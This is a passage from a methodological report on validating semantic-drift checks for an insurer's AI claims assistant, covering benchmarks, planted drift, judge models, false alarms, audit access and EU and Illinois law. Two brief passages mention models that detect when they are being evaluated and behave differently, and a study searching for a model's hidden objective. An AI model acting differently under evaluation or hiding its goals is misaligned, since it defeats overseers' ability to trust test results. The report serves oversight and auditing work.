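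These methods detect a change in the model, which may not affect what it treats as "urgent". A routine software update could trigger an alarm without affecting any claim. A result of no change is also limited. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial sellers of well-known models, warns that the test covers only the sampled outputs and doesn't certify the service. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that drift can also come from retrieved documents, tools or users. A one-letter prompt to the provider would not test these sources.

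The insurer can run a cheap API check every day and repeat the application test for "urgent" whenever the check raises an alarm. The insurer should also run that test on a fixed schedule and after any change to the system prompt or document store.

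## Why drift checks are hard to validate

A significance test can show that a drift score changed by more than chance would explain, but not that a word's meaning changed. For example, a hailstorm can change the topic of the messages, which can produce a highly significant score for "urgent" even if the word's meaning stays the same.

To validate a drift check, an auditor has to show that the score rises when a meaning changes and stays low when only something else changes. This requires evidence about the meaning that doesn't come from the score. A thermometer maker can use melting ice, which has a known temperature, but no instrument measures meaning directly. Cosine distance, neighbour overlap and legibility are all indirect measures of it.

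In *Semantic change at large*, Dubossarsky (2018) pointed out that researchers had long used cosine distance to compare two words, then applied it to one word at two dates without testing whether it was accurate for that purpose. In a later talk, Dubossarsky (2020) separated the claim that word vectors capture meaning from the claim that they capture only meaning. The first claim is supported if the similarity of two words' vectors tends to match people's ratings of how similar the words are. A drift check also needs the second claim to be true, because anything else the vectors capture can change between the two dates.

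The same problem affects embeddings of longer texts. Periti used human ratings of how closely topics were related to test sentence encoders on quotations reused in new contexts. The encoders responded more to similar wording than to related topics, though further training reduced the problem.

### How people supply the ground truth

Researchers usually test drift measures against human judgements. A common procedure is DURel (Diachronic Usage Relatedness), which asks people to compare pairs of sentences that contain the same word. Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 1*, used an extended version to build a shared test for English, German, Swedish and Latin. *Transparent Semantic Change Detection with Dependency-Based Profiles* (2026) still uses that test to compare its method with others. For the three modern languages, the procedure was as follows:

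1. Draw up to 100 uses of a word from an earlier period and 100 from a later one.
2. Show raters pairs of uses and ask how related the meanings are, from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (identical).
3. Link the uses in a network, with the median rating as the strength of each link.
4. Group the uses so that pairs rated 3 or 4 mostly fall together and pairs rated 1 or 2 mostly fall apart. Treat each group as a sense.
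5. Compare how common each sense is in the two periods.

Two hundred uses of a word make 19,900 possible pairs, so the raters judged only a small share, about 800 per English word. The project still took about 1,000 hours and cost twice its original budget.

Schlechtweg and colleagues derived two scores from the groups. The yes-or-no score shows whether a word gained or lost a sense. In the modern languages, this meant that a sense appeared at most twice in one sample and at least five times in the other. The graded score is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two samples' sense shares.

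The binary and graded scores can disagree. The Swedish word "ledning" counts as changed because one of its senses rose from 0 uses to 14, but its graded score is only 0.34. The German word "Eintagsfliege" counts as unchanged because it had the same two main senses in both periods. Its graded score is still 0.66, because the first sense went from 12 uses to 85 and the second from 45 to 6.

"Urgent" would also count as unchanged, because the speed sense already made up 20 of 100 uses in March, before rising to 50. Its graded score would be 0.27, slightly above the average of 0.24 for the English test words. An auditor who says a check "passed SemEval" therefore has to say which of the two scores the check predicted.

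### How far the raters agree

Schlechtweg and colleagues measured agreement by the average correlation between raters' judgements, where 1 is perfect agreement:

| | English | German | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| All rounds | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The English figure fell, probably because later rounds concentrated on pairs that had caused disagreement and were harder to judge. The German and Swedish figures hardly changed. Latin has no figure because only one person rated each word. The final scores may be more reliable than any single rater, since they combine many judgements and the grouping can outweigh a few mistakes.

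In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026) argue that the final labels also depend on the grouping method and the thresholds. The German noun "Seminar" has the label "unchanged" and ranks 39th of 48 for degree of change, but they found strong evidence that its meaning shifted from a university department to the courses taught there. Their reading is also an interpretation, and no higher authority exists to settle the disagreement.

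The texts also contained errors. In the English data, software had labelled "landing" in "sail round an Island without landing" as the noun "land". Raters judged samples with such errors, which may have affected the reference scores.

### What a benchmark correlation is worth

Researchers usually score a drift measure by how well its ranking of the test words correlates with the human ranking. In 2020, the best system averaged 0.527 across the four languages. Newer encoders score higher, but the test is no larger. Phan-Tat and colleagues calculate that a correlation of 0.5 on the 37 English words has a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.71. By the same formula, a correlation of 0.8 has an interval from about 0.64 to 0.89, so two good measures can get very different scores because of which words happen to be in the test.

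A measure can also score well for the wrong reason. Schlechtweg and colleagues chose stable and changed words with similar frequencies, yet several systems' predictions correlated with frequency at more than 0.8. In a related test of how well vectors represent words with several senses, Dubossarsky, Ben-Yosef and colleagues (2018) found that assigning uses to senses at random improved the score. They suggest the gain came from averaging several estimates of each vector, which would have helped whether or not the senses were real.

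### From decades of print to weeks of replies

Even a measure that ranks historical words well may fail on the claims assistant. The English benchmark compares texts from 1810–1860 with texts from 1960–2010, so words had at least a century to change. The assistant's use of many words may change overnight when the provider replaces its model. Its replies also repeat stock sentences, so words appear in much less varied contexts than in novels and newspapers.

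The rating scale can also hide drift. Suppose raters compare "Urgent: the ceiling is coming down" with "Urgent: I need a reply before I travel". The policy treats these messages differently, but the raters have never seen it. Many would reasonably give the pair a 3, for closely related meanings, because both customers want something done soon. The procedure puts pairs rated 3 in the same sense, so the human reference would show no drift in "urgent".

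A comparison of two periods also shows only the net difference between them. Phan-Tat and colleagues note that it can't show when a change began, whether it was gradual, or whether it partly reversed. If the assistant began applying labels too loosely in May and recovered by September, a March-to-September test would miss four months of wrong labels.

*Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science* (Simons, Zichert and Wüthrich, 2025) concludes that researchers in those fields need their own benchmarks, and so does the insurer. Claims handlers can use the written definition to sort 100 uses of a term from each of two months, but doing this for 200 terms would take 40,000 readings, even if only one handler read each use. The insurer could do it for the ten terms with the most serious consequences and rely on planted drift for the rest.

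### Planting a known change

Planted drift is a known change of meaning that an auditor puts into test data to see whether a check finds it. For "urgent", the procedure could be:

1. Take the March conversations that contain the word and split them at random into two groups. Any difference between the groups is noise.
2. In the second group, replace a chosen number of danger conversations with ones where "urgent" means speed. Use real messages if possible.
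3. Make another copy of the second group and replace the same number of danger conversations with different danger conversations from the same source.
4. Run the check on all the groups without telling the person who operates it which copy is which.
5. Repeat with new random splits and with smaller and larger changes, and record how often the check raises an alarm.

The third step controls for the editing itself. If a language model wrote the new conversations, the check might respond to that model's style instead of the new meaning. It would then raise an alarm for both copies.

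The size of the planted change matters a great deal. Suppose the speed sense starts at 20%, the auditor has 100 independent uses from each date, and somebody sorts every use correctly. An ordinary test of two shares at the 0.05 level would then detect the following changes:

| Planted rise in the speed sense | Approximate chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 20% to 25% | 13% |
| 20% to 30% | 37% |
| 20% to 40% | 88% |
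| 20% to 50% | over 99% |

If "urgent" rises from 20% to 50% in equal steps over six months, each step is five percentage points. A check that compares each month with the previous one has only about a 13% chance of detecting the first step, though it would almost always detect the whole change in a single comparison.

Crude word swaps are easier still to detect. An auditor could take sentences about invoices and replace "invoice" with "urgent", which gives "We have sent the urgent to your address." Almost any encoder will give "urgent" an unusual vector here, because the sentence is ungrammatical. In real drift, the assistant can keep writing "We have marked your claim as urgent" but start sending it to different customers. A check that detects every swap could miss this change.

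The auditor can test the application test by planting the change in a copy of the assistant, using an added instruction to treat requests for a quick reply as urgent. This covers the whole process from message to verdict. But an explicit instruction probably produces a more consistent change than real drift, so the auditor should also try weaker versions, such as an instruction that applies only to customers who mention travel.

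### Change scores where nothing changed

An auditor also needs data in which the meaning can't have changed. *Outta Control* (Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall, 2017) shows why by using such data to retest three proposed laws of semantic change. Two, from Hamilton and colleagues, were that frequent words change more slowly and that words with many senses change faster. The third, from earlier work by Dubossarsky and others, was that words for typical members of a category, such as "robin" among birds, change more slowly than words for untypical ones.

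Dubossarsky and colleagues took five-word sequences from English fiction published between 1900 and 1999 and grouped them by decade. They then built two controls. In one, they shuffled the sequences between decades, so every group contained the same mixture. In the other, they drew 30 random samples from 1999 alone. Any law of semantic change that appeared equally strongly in the controls could not be a result of historical change.

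| | Real decades | Shuffled decades |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between frequency and change score | −0.748 | −0.747 |
| Variation in scores explained by frequency | 67% | 56% |
| Explained by frequency and number of senses | 68% | 60% |
| Explained by frequency and typicality | 65% | 60% |

The laws appeared almost as strongly in the shuffled decades, where no change could have happened. The average change score there was lower than in the real decades but still above zero.

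The 1999 samples helped locate the cause. With raw counts of neighbouring words, the correlation between frequency and "change" was −0.915. A standard correction for how common the words are weakened it to −0.295. When Dubossarsky and colleagues compressed the corrected vectors to 300 numbers, the correlation strengthened to −0.793, because compression distorted the vectors of rare words more than those of common ones. Without compression, frequency explained 8% of the variation in "change" in the real decades and none in the shuffled ones.

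These results remove most of the evidence for the laws, but they don't prove the laws false. If noise dominates the scores in both conditions, it could hide a real effect of frequency. Dubossarsky and colleagues accept that the effects may be real but much smaller than researchers had claimed. *Survey of Computational Approaches to Lexical Semantic Change* (2018) treats the controls as a test of whether a claim about change is falsifiable.

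Neighbour overlap avoids comparing vectors across periods, but it makes words in crowded areas look unstable, because tiny movements reorder their neighbours. *Word Embeddings* (2020) trained embeddings repeatedly on the same Wikipedia text and counted how many of a word's nearest neighbours stayed the same. It then predicted this overlap from the spacing of the neighbours alone, assuming that all similarities vary by the same amount between runs. For the single nearest neighbour, predicted and real overlap correlated at 0.968 or higher in all seven languages and with all three training methods. The longer neighbour lists that Gonen and colleagues used may be less affected by crowding.

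Shuffling the dates removes the effect of the hailstorm as well as any drift, because it spreads the insurer's roof claims evenly across the months. A September score far above the shuffled score could therefore still be due entirely to the storm. The auditor also needs a control in which the topic, length or tone changes but handlers have confirmed that the meaning has not.

### When the instrument moves

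A validated check remains valid only while its instruments stay the same. If the insurer scored March's answers with one encoder and September's with its replacement, the difference between the scores would include the effect of changing encoders. In Cao's negation test, the cosine similarity between the same sentence and its paraphrase ranged from 0.82 to 0.95 across nine encoders. A new encoder could therefore change the measured distance between two answers by more than 0.1 even if neither answer had changed.

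A language model used as a judge can change in the same way, and its provider may not announce the update. Suppose the judge assigned the speed sense to 20 of 100 stored uses in March and to 32 of the same 100 in September. If the share of live uses assigned that sense rose from 20% to 50% over the same period, about 12 of the 30 points could come from the change in the judge.

Human raters' standards also change. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues studied people grading the output of language models and named this problem criteria drift. People need criteria before they can grade, but grading changes the criteria, partly in response to the particular outputs they see. For example, a claims handler might start with the rule that only physical danger counts, then add a rule about medicines after reading about a customer who is locked out of her medicine cabinet,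 and apply it to every later message.

If handlers grade the March replies in March and the September replies in September, any change in their criteria will look like a change in the assistant. It could also hide a real change, if handlers gradually get used to the assistant's looser labels. The insurer should have them grade replies from both months in one session, in random order and without dates. It should also repeat some early items near the end to see whether their verdicts have changed. Mixing the replies makes the handlers apply the same criteria to both months on average, though it doesn't ensure that those criteria are right.

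### Judges from the same family

A judge model and the assistant it checks can also drift in the same way. If both come from one provider and share training data, an update may lead both to treat a customer's travel plans as a reason to mark a claim urgent. The assistant then wrongly labels a claim for a scratched table urgent, the judge approves the label, and the check reports no drift. Running the judge again would only repeat the mistake.

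Suppose 40 of 200 labels are wrong, and the judge, which applies the same mistaken interpretation, passes 32 of them along with all 160 correct labels and reports the other eight as errors. If a claims handler reads a random 30 of the 192 labels the judge passed, the chance of finding at least one error is over 99%. The handler needs to read labels the judge passed, because reading only the eight reported errors would just confirm that the judge was right about those eight.

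A judge from another provider is better but not fully independent, since companies train their models on much of the same public text. The test data can also make the check circular. If one model writes the planted conversations and a related model judges them, the two may share a boundary that no claims handler would draw. Phan-Tat and colleagues suggest using language models for a first round of annotation, but want experts to check and correct the results before the work expands.

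| Remedy | What it helps with | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen instrument: a stored encoder or judge that nobody updates | Changes caused by a new instrument | It may misread new words and new kinds of message, and the insurer can't store a model it reaches only through an API |
| Anchor items: fixed examples with human rulings, which the judge scores again at each date | A judge that has changed | They become less like current messages, and a new model may have seen them in training |
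| A second, independent method | Faults specific to one measure | Two measures based on context can make the same mistake |

When the insurer has to replace a frozen instrument, it should run both the old and new versions on the same stored text from every date. If only the new version shows drift, the auditor has to find out which is right before relying on either.

A second method is most useful when it uses different evidence. Zichert and Simons recommend controlled comparisons and several methods. They describe a study of the word "racism" in which models trained on the same texts gave different results depending on their design and settings. The two measures used on MoltBook also barely agreed on which words had moved. For "urgent", an embedding distance and the verdicts on fixed claims make a better pair than two embedding distances, because the verdicts don't depend on the words around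 the label. Disagreement between the pair isn't necessarily an error, since the words around a label and the way it is applied can drift separately.

### Most alarms can be false

Even a good check produces mostly false alarms when real drift is rare. Suppose 4 of the insurer's 200 terms have truly drifted, and the check detects 80% of drifted terms and wrongly flags 5% of stable ones. On average, the results are:

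| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Stable | 9.8 | 186.2 | 196 |
| **Total** | 13 | 187 | 200 |

The check flags about 13 terms, of which about 3 have drifted. A flagged term therefore has about a 25% chance of having drifted, even though the check correctly leaves about 95% of stable terms unflagged.

This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because their designers deliberately include many changed words. In the SemEval English list, 43% of the words had gained or lost a sense. With the same detection and false alarm rates, 92% of the flags on that list would be correct. The percentage would be much lower for an insurer's own vocabulary, where a smaller share of the words have changed.

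The 5% false alarm rate also has to include every stable term that the check flags for any reason. A significance level of 0.05 limits only false alarms from chance. If hailstorms, new reply templates and longer messages raise the false alarm rate to 15%, the check flags about 33 terms, of which only about 3 have actually drifted. Corrections for multiple tests don't solve this, because a change of topic is a real difference in the data and can produce a very small p-value.

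A second method can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose it has the same detection and false alarm rates as the first, and the auditor applies it to the 13 flagged terms. On average it confirms 2.6 of the drifted terms and 0.5 of the stable ones, so 84% of the confirmed terms have really drifted. If it repeats half of the first method's false alarms, only about 34% have. In both cases, requiring both methods to flag a term misses more than a third of the drifted terms. For terms where a missed change could leave a family without heating, having a person read the cases behind every flag from either method would be safer.

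### A validation protocol

The insurer can validate its check before using it on September's data. The limits below are examples, and the auditor should set the actual limits based on the harm a missed change could cause.

| Step | What the auditor does | Result that makes the step fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the test | Write down the reference, the measure, its settings and the alarm threshold | Anyone changes one of them after seeing September's scores |
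| 2. Check the human reference | Have two handlers sort 100 uses by the written definition, with dates hidden | Cohen's kappa is below 0.6, or a handler reverses many verdicts on repeated items |
| 3. Test without change | Split the March uses of each of 200 terms at random and compare the halves | The check flags more than 15 terms, when about 10 would be normal |
| 4. Test irrelevant change | Alter the topic, length or tone of the messages while handlers confirm that the meaning is the same | The check flags clearly more terms than in step 3 |
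| 5. Plant drift | Plant the smallest harmful change 100 times, along with weaker and stronger ones | The check finds fewer than 80, or its score doesn't rise with the size of the change |
| 6. Test the instruments | Score the anchor items again at each date with the same encoder and judge | The scores move by more than they do between repeated runs on one day |
| 7. Look for shared mistakes | Have a handler read 30 labels that the judge approved, and run a second method | The handler finds errors of one kind that the judge never reports |
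| 8. Estimate the false alarms | Combine the measured rates with a range of guesses about how many terms have drifted | The expected number of flags is more than the handlers have time to read |

Step 5 needs many trials because a few trials give only a rough estimate of the true detection rate. If the check finds 16 of 20 planted changes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. If it finds 80 of 100, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%.

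Running step 3 before step 4 helps diagnose why a check fails. A check that fails step 3 is too noisy or has the wrong threshold, which more data or a stricter threshold may fix. A check that passes step 3 but fails step 4 detects real differences unrelated to meaning, and more data would make these false alarms more frequent.

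## Using drift results in an audit

An auditor can use a validated check to find out whether an earlier evaluation still applies, whether logs and explanations mean what their readers assume, and whether the assistant applies "urgent" as the policy defines it. Each question needs a different comparison.

Drift in one term doesn't invalidate a whole evaluation. Suppose the March audit found that the assistant labelled 96% of claims correctly, that the insurer answered 90% of urgent claims within two hours, and that the replies were in clear English. If "urgent" has drifted, the first two findings need new tests, but the third can stand. The auditor can prepare by listing the terms each finding depends on.

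For logs, claims handlers can relabel a random sample of entries from each month using the written definition, without seeing the dates. The sample should include claims that the assistant labelled routine as well as those it labelled urgent. The auditor then recalculates the figures the insurer reported. In the opening example, this would lower the reported 92% for September to 80%.

The auditor can test an explanation by removing the fact it cites. Suppose the assistant writes that it marked a claim urgent because of a leaking roof. If the assistant still marks the claim urgent when the message mentions only a travel date, the leak wasn't necessary for the label.

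To check whether the assistant follows the policy on a given date, the auditor needs correct rulings but no baseline. A drift score can't show whether it complies, because an assistant that hasn't changed may have been breaking the policy all along.

### What each level of access supports

| Access | What the auditor can do | Claim this supports | Claim this doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| API only | Send fixed claims to the assistant, repeat them and ask for definitions | "On these dates, the assistant gave these labels to these claims" | How often it mislabels real customers' claims |
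| API and logs | Also sample live claims, read explanations and follow claims to their outcomes | "About this share of September's urgent labels broke the policy" | How much of the change came from the model |
| API, logs, weights and old versions | Also run old and new versions on the same claims | "Replacing the model caused about this much of the change" | How the next version will behave |

An auditor who has only API access to the insurer's assistant, and no saved outputs from March, can report that the assistant breaks the policy today but not that it has changed. API access here means querying the assistant as the insurer runs it, with its system prompt and documents. Sending the claims to the provider's model without them would test a different system.

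Fixed test claims may also make the assistant look better than it is in live use. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note that some models have detected that they were being evaluated. An auditor with logs can check whether the assistant behaves differently under test by comparing its labels on test claims with its labels on similar live ones.

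Logs can be incomplete and hard to obtain. According to one source that Rao and colleagues cite, logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. Deleting that data can also delete the reason for a label. For example, an entry about a power cut looks routine once somebody has removed the mention of insulin. The auditor could avoid this by reading the full entries on the insurer's premises. Comparing the log with repairers' invoices would help reveal missing entries.

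Rao and colleagues also report a growing consensus that rigorous evaluation requires access to a model's internals. They describe an exercise in which teams looked for a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. This is a good argument for wider access when the auditor is looking for a cause, but a weaker one when the auditor only wants to know whether the assistant calls a scratched table urgent, because the auditor can find that out by sending it the claim.

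### Responding to an alarm

One participant in the NIST workshops said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", and another asked who could act on a finding. The insurer should therefore write down the steps it will take, in order, and name someone responsible for each before the first alarm.

The auditor first repeats the measurement on a new sample and rescores some March outputs to check whether the encoder or judge has changed. They should decide beforehand how many repeats to run, because anyone who keeps repeating a test will eventually get a result without an alarm. One such result doesn't rule out drift, since a check that detects 80% of real changes will miss one in five of them on the repeat.

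If the alarm returns, a claims handler reads the flagged messages, undated and mixed with unflagged ones, and describes what seems to have changed, such as "The assistant treats a travel date as a reason for urgency." The auditor can test this description on 20 new pairs of messages that differ only in whether the customer mentions a trip. If adding the trip changes "routine" to "urgent" in 14 pairs, the description is probably right. If it does so in only one, the handler may have noticed a coincidence.

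To find the cause, the auditor restores one component at a time. Suppose the system now wrongly labels 25 test claims "urgent". Removing the new marketing guide from the search index returns 22 of them to "not urgent", while restoring March's system prompt instead returns two. The guide is then the main cause. The auditor should also try both changes together, because two components can have a joint effect that neither has alone.

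The next step is to judge the harm, and the size of the drift score is a poor guide to it. The Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance defines "Degree of Potential Harm to Consumers" as the severity of the economic impact a consumer might suffer. This definition is too narrow for the claims assistant, because a night without heating may cost a family nothing and still make a baby ill. Harm can also be indirect. When the assistant calls claims for scratched tables urgent, those customers lose nothing, but families in danger may wait longer for a repairer.

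The insurer then either corrects the assistant or revises the definition. After a correction, the insurer should retest the whole reference vocabulary, because an instruction that narrows "urgent" may also narrow "emergency". It should also reopen claims that the assistant wrongly labelled routine and restate any figures it has published.

Frequent corrections can make the test less useful. If the insurer copies each failed test claim into the assistant's instructions, the assistant may handle those claims correctly without getting any better at similar ones. The auditor should keep some test claims that the insurer never sees.

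Revising the definition is reasonable if the assistant's usage is better than the policy. For example, customers with a broken lock may need a faster answer if they are about to travel. But the insurer has to announce the new rule and apply it only from then on. If it rewrites the definition after an alarm and then reports that September's labels comply, it has hidden a violation.

All this can take weeks. If the term affects safety, the insurer should protect customers from the first day, for example by having handlers read every claim that the assistant labels routine.

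### Recording a change that the insurer wants

Some drift is deliberate. If the insurer extends the limit for "urgent" from 24 to 36 hours, the assistant's use of the word should change, and a comparison with the March baseline may well raise an alarm.

The insurer should record such a change before it takes effect. The record needs the old and new wording, the reason, the name of the person who approved it, the starting date and a list of the test claims that should change label. The failed boiler with frost due in 30 hours, for example, should become urgent. Suppose the insurer predicts that nine of the 200 test claims will change, and gets these results:

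| | Predicted to change | Predicted to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Changed** | 8 | 3 |
| **Stayed the same** | 1 | 188 |

The eight claims show that the assistant has largely adopted the new limit, but the one that stayed the same suggests it hasn't done so completely. The three unexpected changes need the same investigation as any other alarm. Without the prediction, the auditor would see 11 changed labels and might attribute all of them to the new policy.

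The insurer then starts a second baseline and keeps the first. For at least a month, it should report response times under both definitions so readers can compare the new figures with earlier ones.

### Two versions of one finding

An auditor could describe the results of the 200-claim test like this:

> The meaning of "urgent" drifted by 18% between March and September. The assistant no longer applies the policy correctly because the provider changed its model. Customers in danger are not getting help. All other terms are stable.

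A defensible version is longer:

> On both 2 March and 14 September 2026, the auditor sent the assistant the same 200 claims, 11 times each. The assistant's majority label changed for 36 claims, from "not urgent" to "urgent" for 30 and the reverse for 6. Under version 1.0 of the insurer's definition, 25 of the 30 should have stayed "not urgent", because the customers only wanted a quick reply. The test set contains more borderline claims than ordinary traffic, so these figures do not estimate the error rate in live use. Both the provider and the insurer made changes during this period, and the auditor has not established which caused the result. The auditor did not test other terms.

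The 18% in the first version is the share of test claims that changed label, not the distance that a meaning has moved, so it depends on which claims the auditor chose. If the auditor had added another 400 easy claims and none had changed label, the figure for the same assistant would have been 6%.

The phrase "no longer understands" is also unjustified, because the test measured labels, not understanding. The auditor is guessing about the cause, because nobody has restored the components one at a time.

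The sentence about customers in danger doesn't match the evidence. In the 25 clear errors, people who didn't need priority were given it. A delay in helping people in real emergencies would be a separate finding, and the auditor would need response times from the logs to support it.

An auditor who has not tested the other terms has no basis for reporting that "all other terms are stable." Even after testing them without an alarm, the auditor should report the smallest change that the test could reliably detect.

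A finding can also be too cautious. "The results may suggest possible differences in the use of some terms" is hard to refute, but it gives the insurer nothing to correct. A defensible finding is definite about the 25 wrong labels and cautious only about what the auditor doesn't know.

### What another auditor needs

A second auditor may want to recalculate the results from stored outputs or run the test again. The report should therefore include:

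- the definition, recorded cases and rulings, with their version number, checksum and any disagreements between handlers
- the exact text of the test claims, the rule for sampling live ones, and the reason for any exclusions
- the date, model name, settings, system prompt and retrieved documents for each run
- every raw output, including failed runs and answers in the wrong format
- the version of the encoder or judge, its instructions and its scores on the anchor items
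- the formula, software, random seeds and noise floor
- the alarm threshold and the tolerance, with evidence that the auditor set them before seeing the results
- all the tests that the auditor ran, including those that found nothing
- the auditor's level of access and anything that the insurer refused to provide

If the provider has retired the model, the second auditor can check the calculations but can't repeat the test. Publishing the test claims would let the insurer tune the assistant to them, so the auditor can instead publish a checksum of the claims file and give the file itself only to later auditors.

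### What the law requires

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to evaluate whether it still complies with the Act's requirements. This general monitoring duty doesn't specifically require a check of meaning. The text as of 27 July 2026, given on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* page, doesn't mention meaning or vocabulary.

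A provider could still include a meaning check in its monitoring plan. The European Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027. The template is voluntary under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, so that providers can adapt monitoring to their own organisations. The preamble lists poor accuracy and unpredictable behaviour among the risks that the Act's requirements address. A provider that measures accuracy by how often its system labels urgent claims correctly needs a stable definition of "urgent".

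The amending regulation also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under the product laws in Annex I. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but the monitoring duty is in Article 72, which is in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, the duty has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. It probably has little effect yet, because the postponed sections contain both the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the requirements that providers have to monitor their systems against.

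The Act's high-risk rules generally apply to systems already in service on the later dates only if their design changes significantly. The rules could therefore not apply to an older assistant whose use of a word drifts without such a change. They may not apply to the claims assistant anyway, because the insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, not home claims.

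The EU's AI Office can order access to some systems, including those built by the same company as the underlying model, and require their operators to keep data and documents. That requirement could preserve the logs needed for a later comparison, but it can't recover March outputs that nobody saved.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US law to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It covers companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, and that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. It would not cover an insurer that only uses such a model. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, annual audits start on 1 January 2028, or within 90 days of a company becoming a large frontier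 developer, and the auditor must have no financial conflicts of interest.

The auditor has to assess the developer's internal controls and whether the developer substantially complies with the law. The bill summary on BillTrack50 describes a framework for catastrophic risk, cybersecurity and governance. None of these general duties is specifically to check meaning.

The law firm Cooley (2026) nevertheless sees the law as part of a shift from documenting risk processes to showing that they work as intended. A meaning check could help show this. Suppose a developer uses a model to label internal reports as "critical safety incidents" or minor faults. If the model starts to apply the "critical" label more narrowly, the developer could fail to report serious incidents even though its written procedure hasn't changed.

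It is unclear whether auditors will look that closely, because the law doesn't define "internal controls" (DLA Piper, 2026). Developers must publish a summary of the findings and a copy of the report, but they can redact trade secrets and security information. Those redactions could remove the details another auditor needs to repeat a test.

The NIST report describes problems but imposes no requirements. Rao and colleagues list detecting drift as a barrier to monitoring, and setting baselines and thresholds as a gap. They also quote a workshop participant on "interpretive drift", but the term refers to how people change their behaviour when they use AI systems, not to a change in what a system means by its words. The report lists how monitoring relates to auditing as an open question.

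### Does an audit need word-level checks?

There is a good case for leaving out embedding distances, sense counts and similar measures. Wrong decisions harm customers, and an application test measures decisions directly. The insurer can also monitor outcomes such as complaints, response times and wasted visits. If the distance score for "urgent" rises while the labels and outcomes stay the same, no customer has been harmed. Word-level measures also react to hailstorms and new reply templates, so they produce more alarms to investigate.

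The main objection is that application tests and outcome monitoring give information only about the cases they include. Suppose 3% of traffic is a new kind of message from the new phone app, and the 200 test claims from March contain none. Repeating the test won't show how the assistant handles those messages. A word-level measure applied to 3,000 replies would include about 90 replies to them, provided those replies contain the word.

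Outcome monitoring has gaps too. A family whose emergency the assistant labelled routine might repair the boiler themselves and never complain. Rao and colleagues quote another paper's warning that correct labels for deployed systems are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Some uses of a word also involve no decision. If the assistant calls a backlog "urgent" in a summary for the insurer's board, there is no claim label to test.

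The objection is sound, but word-level checks only partly solve the problem. They miss every reply that doesn't contain the word, such as the one that asked a family without heating to write again if the house got colder. A random sample of 200 live claims would include about six of the new app messages, regardless of their wording, and a handler could judge each one against the policy.

For a term that triggers an action, the insurer should therefore prioritize the application test and a random live sample. A word-level measure can help it choose more messages to read and find new claims for the test, but an alarm from this measure shouldn't count as a finding until someone has read the messages that triggered it. For summaries and explanations with no decision to test, a word-level measure may be the only practical way to check all the text.
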